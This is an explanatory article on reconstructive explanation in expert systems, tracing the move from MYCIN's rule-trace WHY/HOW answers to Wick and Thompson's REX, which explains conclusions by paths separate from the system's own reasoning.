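# Reconstructive explanation in expert systems: explaining a conclusion by a different path from the one that produced it

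## What did early expert systems show when asked to explain themselves?

Reconstructive explanation is a way for a computer program to explain a conclusion by a different path from the one that produced it. Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed it in the late 1980s for expert systems, which solve problems in a narrow field using knowledge taken from human specialists. At the time, these systems usually explained a conclusion by displaying the rules they had applied. That practice came largely from MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections.

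### Rules, goals and the trace

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field. A rule has the form "if A and B, then C", where A and B are its premises and C its conclusion. The inference engine is the code that applies the rules to a particular case. Knowledge engineers help a specialist put knowledge into rules, and end users later consult the finished system for advice.

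In forward chaining, an inference engine starts from known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. In backward chaining, MYCIN's main method, it starts from a goal and looks for rules whose conclusions bear on that goal. The premises of those rules then become goals themselves, and if the rules cannot settle a premise, the program prompts the user for the information.

Southwick's 1991 review of the field, *Explaining reasoning*, uses the example of a broken-down car. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule that if the engine splutters, the fuel filter may be clogged. Starting from the goal of finding the fault, the program reaches this rule, has no information about spluttering, and asks the driver. The driver says yes, and the program concludes that the filter may be clogged. The record of these steps is the trace. Put into English, it reads roughly like this: you told me that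 the engine spluttered, and a spluttering engine points to the filter. This accurately reports what the program did, but it doesn't explain to the driver how a clogged filter is connected to spluttering.

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members, Edward Shortliffe gave the early program a RULE command that printed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At weekly meetings, the team realized that the same rule in English would give a physician at least part of the reason the program was asking a question. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY, added a HOW command, and made the program keep a full trace.

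Translating the rules into English was fairly mechanical. Every rule used elements from a library of about 60, and each element had an English template with blanks. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one rule in both LISP and English in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The LISP premise "SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG" becomes a statement that the organism's gram stain (a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups) is "gramneg". The conclusion has a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the premises support it. The program translates this rule's factor of .8 as "strongly suggestive evidence".

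The trace was a tree. Each node held a goal, the question or rules the program had used to pursue it, and a note of which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed. When a premise raised a new goal, the program added a node below. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down it.

In the sample consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is trying, Rule 037. Three of the rule's premises already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not start in hospital, the last premise also holds, and there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to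 the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY brings up a higher-level rule, Rule 003, which uses the category to determine the organism's identity. The physician can also type HOW to ask about any item in these replies. MYCIN shows Rule 027 as the source of the finding about oxygen, and for the gram stain it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the physician entered the result.

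Davis wrote this explanation code as part of a program named TEIRESIAS. A draft chapter on it, *Explanation* (1980), states the underlying assumption that a recap of a program's actions can serve as an explanation if it has the right level of detail. Accuracy came first among the design criteria and comprehensibility second. The chapter describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive, and a practical reason to resist it: a tool for finding errors has to show what happened.

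TEIRESIAS let users shorten the recap. It scored each rule by −log CF, where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a factor of 1.0 and scores zero, which seems right, since restating a definition teaches the user little. With natural logarithms, a rule with a factor of .8 scores about 0.22 and a rule with a factor of .2 about 1.6. The program scaled the full chain of reasoning from the current question to the top goal to a length of 10, so a physician who typed WHY 4 received a single answer covering roughly four-tenths of it. The chapter concedes that the formula has no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities, and that it ignores what the user already knows. The formula was useful because it let users choose how much detail to see, though the explanation could include only steps the program had taken.

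MYCIN's final choice of drugs was meant to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs and side effects as possible. Much of this step ran in ordinary LISP code outside the rules, so neither command could explain it.

### The missing reason

MYCIN treated WHY as "what do you want this answer for?" *Explanation* points out that a newcomer might well be asking something else, such as why it is true that a gram-negative rod caught in hospital is likely to be *Pseudomonas*. The reason is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, a fact that MYCIN did not represent.

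William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, ran into the same gap within a few months, over a rule that forbids the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under seven. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what all the words in the rule meant but being unable to see why it was correct. The rule is correct because tetracycline permanently discolours young children's teeth. Clancey's chapter *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of an article from 1983 (where the age is eight), sets out the steps: the drug binds in the child's growing bones, the teeth discolour, this is an undesirable change in the body, and so the physician should not give the drug. MYCIN went straight from the patient's age to the instruction not to prescribe. Its advice was sound without the intermediate steps, but asking WHY could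 not reveal them because they were not in the rule.

The gap became a practical problem when Clancey tried to use a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The team had expected simply to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) describes how little it could help a student as "completely surprising".

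The problem also occurred in programs that weren't built on if-then rules. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that adjusted doses of a heart drug and produced explanations from its own code and execution trace. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered. One asked why the program wanted to reduce the dose temporarily. Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program had adjusted the dose correctly but could not have given that explanation, because its programmers had needed the reason only to write the code, which could run without it.

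Researchers called rules like MYCIN's "compiled knowledge" because they keep a specialist's conclusions but not the reasons. Clancey doubted that anyone had first worked through the reasons and then removed them, as the term suggests. Physicians who followed a rule often could not say why it was right, or justified it so slowly and tentatively that they plainly did not go through that reasoning at the bedside. The intermediate steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced physician does not need to revisit them.

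The reasons behind a rule start to matter in unusual cases. A physician who knows that children are not given tetracycline because it discolours their teeth can decide to prescribe it anyway when an untreated infection might kill the child. MYCIN had only the prohibition, so it had no basis for making that exception.

### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey sorted the knowledge behind a rule into three roles. Support is why the rule is right, such as the effect on teeth. Strategy is the plan that decides which goals and hypotheses come first. Structure is the set of categories that a strategy uses to find the rules it needs, such as common and unusual causes of meningitis. Southwick applied the scheme to the broken-down car. An explanation from strategy would be that an engine has three subsystems to check, and that the program began with fuel because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem.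 An explanation from support would be that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor.

The trace was a poor guide to strategy. MYCIN did have an overall plan. It established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. But the plan existed only in the order in which authors had written the premises of their rules, and nothing marked that order as deliberate. The order of competing rules had no such purpose, because MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when somebody had typed the rules in. A student might suppose that MYCIN had a medical reason to ask about alcoholism before steroids, but it did so because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543.

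Early expert systems were only a little better at explaining structure. Clancey found that MYCIN's knowledge base nowhere stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium, so Southwick seems to overstate the case in treating structure as the one kind of knowledge that a trace can draw on.

Two later systems, Clancey's NEOMYCIN and Swartout's XPLAIN, tried to record such knowledge explicitly. Even when a system has this knowledge, somebody has to decide how much of it to present. The causes behind the tetracycline rule lead quickly into the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied with an explanation that stops at the drug's effect on teeth. Clancey's view is that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already accept. An explanation can do this without being true. For years, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that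 low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful aid to memory. By 1993 he had also given up the idea that a justification objectively proves a rule. People can find any number of arguments for or against the same rule as circumstances change.

### Clutter

The trace left out the reasons but included a good deal that no physician wanted. Programmers write some rules to keep records, save time or make the dialogue run smoothly, and a faithful replay includes those along with the medical rules.

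When asked how it had dealt with a patient's myxedema, a thyroid condition, the Digitalis Advisor reported adding myxedema to one list, removing it from a second, setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding myxedema to a third list. Most of these steps only recorded information for later use. The important fact, that the program was about to lower the dose, appears only as the number 0.67.

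MYCIN's screening clauses caused a milder problem. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. Age has no bearing on the infection in that rule; the clause keeps the program from asking the physician about a child's drinking. On the screen, though, it looked like a medical criterion equal to the others. The explanations also included internal names. "Gramneg" is a value from the program's data, and the awkward phrase "for which therapy should cover", used of organisms, resembles the name of a parameter, COVERFOR.

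Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, adds that early traces were repetitive, since a deduction made twice appeared twice, and that users who wanted a broad overview got minute detail instead. The explanations followed the structure of the knowledge base, which its writers had designed mainly to produce correct answers, so better wording would not have fixed these problems.

### Two audiences

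Still, the trace worked well for developers who were debugging the program. *Explanation* includes a session in which the developers deliberately removed a rule from MYCIN and then looked for the fault. The altered program named *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause in a case where the expert rejected it. TEIRESIAS printed the rule behind this conclusion, which depended on the organism's category being unknown. Using the HOW command, the expert found that two rules had tried to establish the category and failed. A second HOW showed which premise had made the first rule fail, and the expert began to type in a new rule. Any internal detail on the screen could be a clue, including the failed rules, which TEIRESIAS listed only during debugging, on the view that the average observer had no use for them.

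That session served the people who build and maintain a system, and they were the first to ask for explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* credits much of its authors' early thinking to a 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who argued that experts could improve a medical program only if it showed the steps of its deductions, so that they could correct the wrong ones. The MYCIN team extended the argument to the physicians who would consult the finished program, and a later survey of physicians confirmed that they cared about explanations. But the two groups ask about different things. A knowledge engineer wants to know what the program did in order to find the wrong steps, whereas a physician with a sick patient mostly wants to know whether the recommendation is right, and carries the moral and legal responsibility for acting on it.

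The trace helps more with the physician's question if the physician already knows the medicine behind Rule 037 and can judge whether the rule fits the patient. Otherwise, the physician can only take it on trust. Gilbert argues more generally that a trace helps an engineer who is debugging but is of limited value to typical users, who would already have to know a lot about the rules to make sense of it. Southwick proposes judging an explanation by whether it leaves the user able to act on the system's conclusion or refute it, and warns that some explanations make people happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to challenge it.

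## What is reconstructive explanation, and where did the idea come from?

A physician deciding whether to follow a program's advice needs a good argument for it, and the program's own steps may not provide one. In a 1988 workshop paper titled *The Line of Reasoning versus the Line of Explanation*, Paris, Wick and Thompson called the steps by which a system reaches its conclusion the "line of reasoning" and the steps it presents to the listener as leading to that conclusion the "line of explanation".

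In MYCIN, the line of explanation was a trimmed and translated copy of the line of reasoning. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls this high coupling, where coupling is the degree to which the line of explanation has to stay within what the line of reasoning contained.

Decoupling the two lines removes that restriction, so the explainer can use knowledge that played no part in solving the problem and can connect the facts of the case to the conclusion by steps the system never took. It can still use the trace. In Wick's description, a reconstructive explainer takes some elements of the line of reasoning and works out plausible, possibly new, connections between them.

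High coupling burdened the people who built expert systems, because every decision about how a system should solve problems also determined what it could explain. Wick reports that they often realized this only in retrospect. Once problem solving and explanation were decoupled, a knowledge engineer could choose a strategy too complicated for end users to follow, and the explainer could substitute a simpler one when presenting the solution.

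Wick and Thompson (1989) presented the proposal in *Reconstructive Explanation* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They began with the mismatch between what engineers and end users need. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganize the line of reasoning substantially and bring in further knowledge of the field. They therefore treated explanation as a complex problem in its own right and gave it a separate reasoning process.

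### Omission, addition and a different route

Taking a different route is a bigger change than leaving steps out or adding background knowledge, though the three are easily confused. For example, suppose the program found the clogged fuel filter in the broken-down car by elimination. It checked the ignition, the cooling and the rest of the fuel system, found nothing wrong, and had only the filter left. The driver had also mentioned that the engine spluttered before it died, but none of the rules used this.

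An explainer that leaves out steps might report that everything except the fuel filter passed its test. This is much shorter than the full list of tests, but it still describes what the program did.

If the explainer adds background knowledge, it might mention that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor. The program didn't need this fact to find the fault, but the driver may need it to see why the filter matters.

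An explainer that takes a different route might tell the driver that an engine short of petrol splutters and then dies, and that a clogged filter is a likely cause of the shortage. The driver can follow this argument and check it against what happened on the road. It may well be a better argument than the one from elimination, but the program did not use the spluttering to reach its conclusion.

One way to tell these apart is to remove everything that the program did not use. The shortened explanation loses nothing. The explanation with added background loses the sentence about petrol, but the rest still leads to the filter. The argument from spluttering no longer supports the conclusion, because the steps that supported it were new, and only in this case did the explainer have to find its own argument.

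### BLAH and the user's view

Systems from the early 1980s had already moved some way from the plain trace. Weiner's BLAH, published in 1980, kept two views of its knowledge, one for the system and one for the user. According to *History*, a thesis chapter on expert-system explanation, a knowledge engineer built the system's view, and BLAH added whatever the user told it to the user's view. It added its own inferences to both. BLAH solved problems with the system's view, then used the user's view to remove from the explanation anything the user already knew or could work out.

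One of BLAH's subjects was US income tax. In an example that *History* reproduces, BLAH explains that Peter counts as Harry's dependent because Peter makes less than 750 dollars, is under 19, and has Harry's support. After an "uh" copied from human speech, the program adds that Peter makes so little because he does not work, and that Harry provides more than half of his support. The "uh" marks where BLAH removed part of its tree of reasons to explain separately afterwards, which it did when any point in the tree had more than two others below it. It could also give a conclusion before the reason for it.

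BLAH's two sets of information, or views, helped it to leave out steps of its reasoning and rearrange the rest, but did not give it a second way of reaching the conclusion. Gilbert describes its explanation as a proof trace that BLAH pruned, restructured and turned into English, and *History* quotes Weiner as saying that BLAH used the user's view to decide what to delete. Southwick's description of BLAH as reasoning with one set of information and generating its explanations from the other therefore makes it sound more like a reconstructive explainer than it was.

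### Skipping what the user does not know

BLAH left out what the user already knew. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (first published in 1982), Wallis and Shortliffe also wanted to leave out what the user would not understand. Their prototype stored medical knowledge as a network of causes and effects, and whoever built the network scored each concept for complexity and for importance.

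Their main example is a chain of seven rules from hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) to kidney stones. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. If the rating is *e*, the program mentions a concept when its complexity lies between *e* and *e* + 2, or when its importance is at least *e* + 2. It always mentions the two ends of the chain. A request for more detail raises the upper limit on complexity by another 2. Applied to the scores in the example, the rule gives these results:

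| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Mentioned at expertise 3 | Mentioned at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes |
| Hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
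| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes |

A user at level 3 therefore reads only that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia and that hypercalcemia causes kidney stones. Neither statement corresponds to a single rule in the network; the program generated both to bridge the concepts it had skipped. Still, each statement follows from the rules it replaces, so the user gets a coarser version of the program's own chain of reasoning.

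Another of Wallis and Shortliffe's examples comes closer to a separate line of explanation. The program can infer from raised bilirubin in the amniotic fluid that a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. If the user asks why, the program answers from a stored text that runs in the opposite direction, from cause to effect. The breakdown releases bilirubin compounds into the fetal circulation, and they pass into the fluid. The program then uses other rules in the network to list other possible causes of the same finding, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury, to show why the inference is uncertain. Much of this answer was not a step in the inference, but Wallis and Shortliffe still required that explanations "must adequately represent the reasoning processes of the program".

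### Two knowledge bases

In a 1991 review, Southwick drops the requirement that an explanation follow the program's own reasoning. Southwick argues that people understand an explanation by relating it to their own mental model of the subject, which is very different from an expert system's model. The system generally searches its whole knowledge base, whereas people jump to a hypothesis on incomplete information and then work with it. An explanation in human terms would therefore have to include a step the program never took. One solution is to have two knowledge bases, an efficient and complete one for reasoning and another, built from the user's concepts, for explanation.

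Southwick accepts that such an explanation need not be completely true, as long as it is useful within the user's understanding of the subject. Clancey takes the same view of saying that bacteria "eat" glucose. Children learn about centrifugal force because it accounts for things they have noticed and fits the way they already think. A physicist talking to a child does not have to add that it isn't a true force.

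This goes further than decoupling requires. A teacher who simplifies physics by using centrifugal force tells the child something false about the world, whereas a reconstructed argument about the fuel filter can be entirely true of the car and wrong only as an account of how the program found the fault. A second knowledge base allows both kinds of inaccuracy, but they carry different risks. Someone who relies on a false but handy simplification may go wrong in a later case that it doesn't fit. Southwick noted that explaining electric current as water in pipes works up to a point, but that nobody knew how a program should choose such an analogy, or how it could recognize where the analogy fails and switch to another.

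### What does the explanation describe?

If the steps in an explanation are not the ones the program took, it is unclear what the explanation describes. In 1992 Wick and Thompson defined explanation as an operation that takes the working of an information-processing system as input and produces a description of that working as output. Kühn and Birk (1993) quote this definition in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* and say that it captures trace-based explanation well but is "rather misleading" about reconstructive explanation.

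They had built their own reconstructive explainer, RIETO, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. Its inputs are the description of the part and the workshop, the knowledge base, the finished plan and a question about one detail of that plan. The trace is an optional input in their general scheme, and RIETO does not use it.

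Kühn and Birk take their idea of a correct explanation from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Let *E* be the detail in question. An explanation *X* combines a set *T* of general statements with a set *A* of facts about the case, so that

*X* = *T* ∪ *A*, and *X* ⇒ *E*.

In words, the general statements and the facts together imply the detail. *X* must not contain *E* itself, since that would be circular, and should contain nothing unnecessary. Suppose a user asks why a cut needs a cutting insert of size 15. The answer combines a textbook recommendation in *T*, that cuts with a medium chip section should use a square insert of size 15, with the fact in *A* that this cut has a medium chip section.

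This definition does not mention how anyone arrived at the plan. RIETO can therefore explain a plan that a human expert wrote, even though no program produced it. Wick and Thompson's definition does not cover such explanations.

The objection applies more strongly to an explainer's output than to its input. Wick and Thompson's system, REX, starts from the expert system's reasoning, and Kühn and Birk note that it lets its operator set the degree of coupling. But when the coupling is loose, its output no longer describes that reasoning.

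Wick credits Chandrasekaran and colleagues with distinguishing world explanations from decision explanations. A world explanation accounts for something in the world, such as how the heart works, while a decision explanation gives the steps behind a piece of problem solving. Southwick similarly separates scientific explanation from the explanation of reasoning. If a dog comes in soaking wet, rain explains why the dog is wet, but explaining how someone came to think of rain is a different task.

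Wick and Thompson's definition fits decision explanations. RIETO's answer about the insert is closer to a world explanation, since it concerns metal cutting and would be equally good no matter who planned the cut. Problems arise when a listener mistakes one kind for the other. "The filter is clogged because the engine spluttered and died" could be read as an argument about the car or as a report of what the program did. The charge that reconstructive explainers deceive their users depends largely on this ambiguity.

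Wick also suggests using reconstruction for more than world explanations. An expert system might use a reconstructive explainer to work out how various hypotheses could have arisen, and then put more confidence in those supported by several problem-solving methods. The explainer's output would have the form of a decision explanation, although nobody had made the decisions it described.

### The workshops of 1988, 1990 and 1993

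Wick's 1994 article is also the main account of how other researchers received these ideas. Wick describes "heated discussion" at the explanation workshops held with the US national AI conferences of 1988 and 1990. Participants disagreed about whether explanation is a primary task for an expert system, equal to solving the problem, or something to add once the problem solving works. By the 1993 workshop, at that year's international conference, most participants thought it was primary. Wick calls this a significant change of mind-set and says the meeting's other main trend was the growing acceptance of reconstructive techniques.

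Researchers can agree that explanation is a primary task without adopting reconstruction. Wick counts Swartout among those who already treated explanation as problem solving in its own right, but Swartout's XPLAIN drew its explanations from a record of how the program had been written. The workshop participants were more guarded about reconstruction itself. They thought that a system's actual method remained useful mainly for comparative questions, such as "what if?" and "why not?". Reconstruction could remove the need to consult the method even for these questions, they concluded, but only for some classes of user, and it raised "a number of difficult issues".

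They also discussed a closer relationship, in which explaining could change the reasoning. People often notice a mistake while describing a problem to a colleague. Wick thought a reconstructive explainer might help an expert system in a similar way, for instance by trying to justify a rule the system had learned from experience and finding exceptions to it. Replaying the trace would be unlikely to help in this way, since the trace contains only what the system has already considered.

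Wick both reported on this debate and took a side in it. He had co-written the 1988 paper on the two lines and, according to a biographical note in AI Magazine, chaired that year's workshop. In his article, he gives his own perspective on the 1993 discussions and argues openly for the view he reports as gaining support. He gives no count of opinions, and a workshop on explanation and problem solving may have attracted people who already thought the two belonged together. RIETO is better evidence that the approach had spread, because Kühn and Birk had adopted it in Kaiserslautern by March 1993, months before the workshop met.

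## How does Wick and Thompson's REX build an explanation?

REX, short for Reconstructive Explainer, was Wick and Thompson's prototype of their proposal. They gave their longest account of its design in a journal article, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). REX started work only after an expert system had finished. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues explain in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that the expert system stays unchanged and a separate process builds a causal chain from the input data to the system's conclusion.

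Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, divide REX's process into four steps. The expert system produces a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selects which clues to pass on, taking into account the problem's restrictions. An explanation module then searches its own knowledge of the field for concepts that justify the remaining clues, and a final module puts the result into English.

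MYCIN had counterparts to most of this, but nothing like the explanation module, which can introduce a step that the expert system never took. The module has to connect the clues, which might include a fact that the expert system relied on or a hypothesis that it considered.

### Knowledge written for explaining

The explanation module uses what *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review of the field, calls a "textbook representation", because much of its content comes from textbooks on the subject. The representation stores relationships between goals (questions to settle), hypotheses (possible answers) and cues (observations that point towards a hypothesis). Barzilay and colleagues add that its rules mostly concern causes, and that it is completely separate from the knowledge base the expert system uses.

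A link from a cue to a hypothesis looks much like one of MYCIN's rules, except that the link has causal knowledge around it. An explainer designed like REX could store the steps missing from MYCIN's tetracycline rule in its own knowledge base, while MYCIN kept using the short rule. The knowledge engineer would not have to rewrite a rule that already gave good advice.

Someone has to write the additional knowledge base and keep it up to date, though. If an engineer corrects a rule in the expert system but forgets to update the textbook knowledge, the explainer may be unable to support the new conclusion, or may support it with an outdated argument. Kühn and Birk's RIETO avoided some of this work by using the same knowledge base to make plans and to explain them. Barzilay and colleagues also object that finding causal chains a second time largely repeats what the expert system has just done.

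### The concrete dam

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates REX with the example of a concrete dam. Water from the reservoir seeps under such a dam and pushes up against its base. This uplift pressure works against the weight that holds the dam in place, so engineers install drains to carry the water away. In the example, the pressure is too high, and the expert system concludes that the cause is soil eroding under the dam.

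REX's explanation is two sentences long. The first identifies damage to the drainage pipes as a sign that internal erosion is causing the high uplift pressure. The second explains that erosion would break the pipes, which would slow the drainage and raise the pressure. The goal is to find the cause of the uplift pressure, the cue is the broken pipes, and the hypothesis is erosion.

The explanation module has to find a path through the textbook representation that joins these three. One way is to begin with the high pressure and ask what could produce it. Slow drainage could. Broken pipes could slow the drainage, and the inspection has found broken pipes, so the path now includes a known fact. Erosion could break the pipes, and erosion is the conclusion that the expert system reached, so the search can stop. The completed path is:

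internal erosion → broken pipes → slow drainage → high uplift pressure

A search that began with erosion would find the same chain. Either way, the module has a narrower task than the expert system, which has to compare erosion with other possible causes to diagnose the dam. The module is given the cause and only has to find one acceptable path to it.

The broken pipes help make the explanation persuasive because they are in the middle of this path. They are evidence of erosion, which can break pipes, and they connect the erosion to the pressure that worries the engineers. Barzilay and colleagues' phrase about a causal chain from the data to the conclusion needs some care, because in a diagnosis the argument runs in that direction but the causes usually run from the conclusion to the data. REX's explanation follows the argument in its first sentence and the causes in its second.

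The explanation shows that erosion would account for the findings, but not that it accounts for them better than other causes would. Pipes can also break because of age, poor installation or ground movement. An engineer deciding whether to dig up the foundation would want to know about the alternatives too.

### The trace beside the explanation

The review prints the explanation of the dam but not the trace behind it. An invented trace can still show what reconstruction changes. Suppose the expert system took these steps:

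1. It set the goal of finding the cause of the high uplift pressure.
2. It checked the level of the reservoir, which was normal.
3. It checked the base of the dam for cracks and found none.
4. It asked about the drainage pipes and learned that they were broken.
5. It applied a rule that high pressure and broken pipes indicate internal erosion, with a certainty factor of .7.
6. It recorded erosion as the cause and closed the goal.

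The table compares this trace with REX's two sentences.

| Content | Invented trace | REX's explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of the pressure | Step 1 | Implied by the first sentence | Kept |
| Normal reservoir level | Step 2 | Absent | Dropped |
| No cracks in the base | Step 3 | Absent | Dropped |
| Broken pipes | Step 4 | Start of the first sentence | Moved to the front |
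| The rule's certainty factor | Step 5 | Absent | Dropped |
| Erosion as the cause | Steps 5 and 6 | First sentence, before the mechanism | Moved forward |
| Erosion breaks pipes | Absent | Second sentence | Added |
| Broken pipes slow the drainage | Absent | Second sentence | Added |
| Slow drainage raises the pressure | Absent | Second sentence | Added |

For this trace, REX's explanation is closer to the expert system's reasoning than it looks. REX left out some steps, rearranged others and added background knowledge, but it did not have to find a new argument. Removing everything the expert system did not use would remove the account of the mechanism, but the broken pipes would still be evidence of erosion.

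Suppose instead that the expert system settled on erosion by elimination. The broken pipes were in the inspection report, but no rule used them. REX could still produce the same two sentences, but the whole argument would be new. A reader who saw only the explanation could not tell this case from the previous one, because the difference is in the trace.

Later summaries sometimes blur this difference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates reconstructive explanation with a program that classifies a picture of a bird. The explanation mentions the bird's colour, which contributed to the classification, and leaves out the background, which the program analysed but found had no effect on the result. This is a shortened account of what the program did, so a trace-based explainer could produce it by deleting the irrelevant features, without a second line of reasoning.

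### Choosing a path and putting it into words

The dam example has only one path. A larger knowledge base would often contain several, so the explainer would need a way to rank them. Neither Lacave and Díez nor Barzilay and colleagues describe how REX ranked paths, but an addition to the example shows why the choice matters.

Suppose the inspectors also noticed that the water seeping out below the dam was cloudy with soil. This is a direct sign of erosion under the dam, and it needs only one causal link, because erosion puts soil in the water. The path through the broken pipes needs three links. A program that chose the shortest path would mention the cloudy water, but the listener would not learn how erosion raises the uplift pressure, which was the original question. If the program instead chose paths ending at the goal, it would mention the pipes, although broken pipes are weaker evidence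 of erosion. To select whatever the expert system had used, it would need to consult the clues first.

These preferences can affect what the listener does, because the listener will probably take the fact in the explanation to be the reason for the conclusion and may check that fact before acting. An engineer who hears about cloudy water will take a sample, while one who hears about the pipes will inspect them. If the sample is clear, the first engineer may reject a conclusion that the expert system based on something else.

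The module's last step is to turn the path into language. Lacave and Díez class REX's output as macro-level, meaning it covers the main chain from evidence to conclusion. MYCIN's answers were micro-level, since each focused on a particular rule. A physician using MYCIN had to type WHY or HOW repeatedly to piece together the larger argument, while REX gives its whole argument about the dam in two sentences.

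REX was less flexible about its audience. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) presents the separation of explanation from reasoning as a way to adapt explanations to different users, so that a layperson might get a simple account and a specialist a technical one. But Lacave and Díez place REX among the non-adaptive methods, which do not update what they know about the user during a session and generally offer a fixed level of detail. Wallis and Shortliffe's older prototype did let users rate their own expertise. Even with the separation, such tailoring requires a model of the user. According to Wick, the participants in the 1993 workshop listed this among six models that an expert system needs to support explanation. The others cover the artifact (here, the dam), the solution, the process, the domain and control.

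### Setting the degree of coupling

In the process that Lacave and Díez describe, REX's operator would naturally set the coupling through the filter. The more clues the filter passes on, and the more of them the explanation must include, the less freedom the module has to choose its own path.

At the tightest setting, the filter would let every step through and the explainer could use nothing else. The invented trace would produce something like this: the reservoir level was normal, the base had no cracks, the pipes were broken, and high pressure with broken pipes indicates erosion. This is close to a MYCIN explanation in better English. A knowledge engineer could use it to find which rule to examine, but an end user would learn nothing about how broken pipes could be connected to erosion.

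At the loosest setting, the filter would pass on only the conclusion, and the explainer could use any fact about the case. It might cite the cloudy water as evidence of erosion, even if the expert system had never received that information. The argument could be excellent, but it would share only its conclusion with the expert system's reasoning.

Between these extremes, the explainer might have to keep the broken pipes in its explanation but be free to choose the links around them. REX's two sentences would fit this setting if the expert system had used the pipes. The listener would then get an accurate report of the main evidence, along with a mechanism that the expert system did not need. Confalonieri and colleagues say that explanations in rule-based systems are typically meant to reconstruct the system's behaviour precisely. That description fits tight coupling well but becomes less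 accurate as the designer loosens the coupling.

Loose coupling also makes the explanation less dependent on how the expert system works. Wick describes the traditional situation as a matrix whose three dimensions are the problem, the model and the method. The problem might be diagnosis or design. The model might describe the functions of an object's parts or its physical structure. The method might be to propose solutions and test them, or to find hypotheses that cover the findings and then look for differences between those hypotheses. With a trace-based explainer, a change in any of the three changes what the system can explain. Two dam programs that used different methods would give different explanations even if they agreed about the erosion. Under loose coupling, they could share an explainer and give the same explanation.

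This is convenient for an end user who only wants to know about the dam, but it defeats the purpose for an engineer comparing the two programs. Kühn and Birk hold that only a trace-based explanation can show whether a system works correctly. Suppose a typing error makes the rule in step 5 fire whenever the pipes are intact, and a second error records these broken pipes as intact. The program then concludes that there is erosion, but only by accident. A loosely coupled explainer would still find a sound path from the broken pipes to erosion, and neither error would appear in it. An engineer would therefore want the coupling as tight as possible, which is one reason to make it adjustable.

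### Evidence that the explanations were better

In the abstracts of their 1989 and 1992 papers, Wick and Thompson argued that their model led to "significant improvements over traditional approaches". Two years later, Wick went further, citing the 1992 article as having demonstrated that a reconstructive explainer can generate better explanations. Neither abstract mentions a test with users, and neither does Wick's later article or Lacave and Díez's review.

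These accounts describe two kinds of support for the claim, Wick and Thompson's argument from the needs of end users and a working prototype. The prototype shows that a program can reorganize a line of reasoning and add to it. The explanation of the dam contains a mechanism that a list of rules would lack. This is good evidence that such explanations are possible.

The example is much weaker evidence that reconstructive explanations help people. REX's two sentences are easier to read than a trace, but a reader might also accept them more readily when the diagnosis is wrong. Testing this would require giving users both correct and incorrect conclusions, with different kinds of explanation, and measuring how often they accepted each. A single well-chosen example cannot settle the question, particularly when nothing in it suggests that the conclusion was mistaken.

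REX seems to have had little practical use, which might have provided some evidence of how well it worked. Lacave and Díez call it a prototype and observe that research on explanation seldom reached real applications. They add that most expert systems in use in 2004 gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had. REX's limited use is therefore no more evidence against reconstruction than against other approaches to explanation.

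### Feeding explanations back into problem solving

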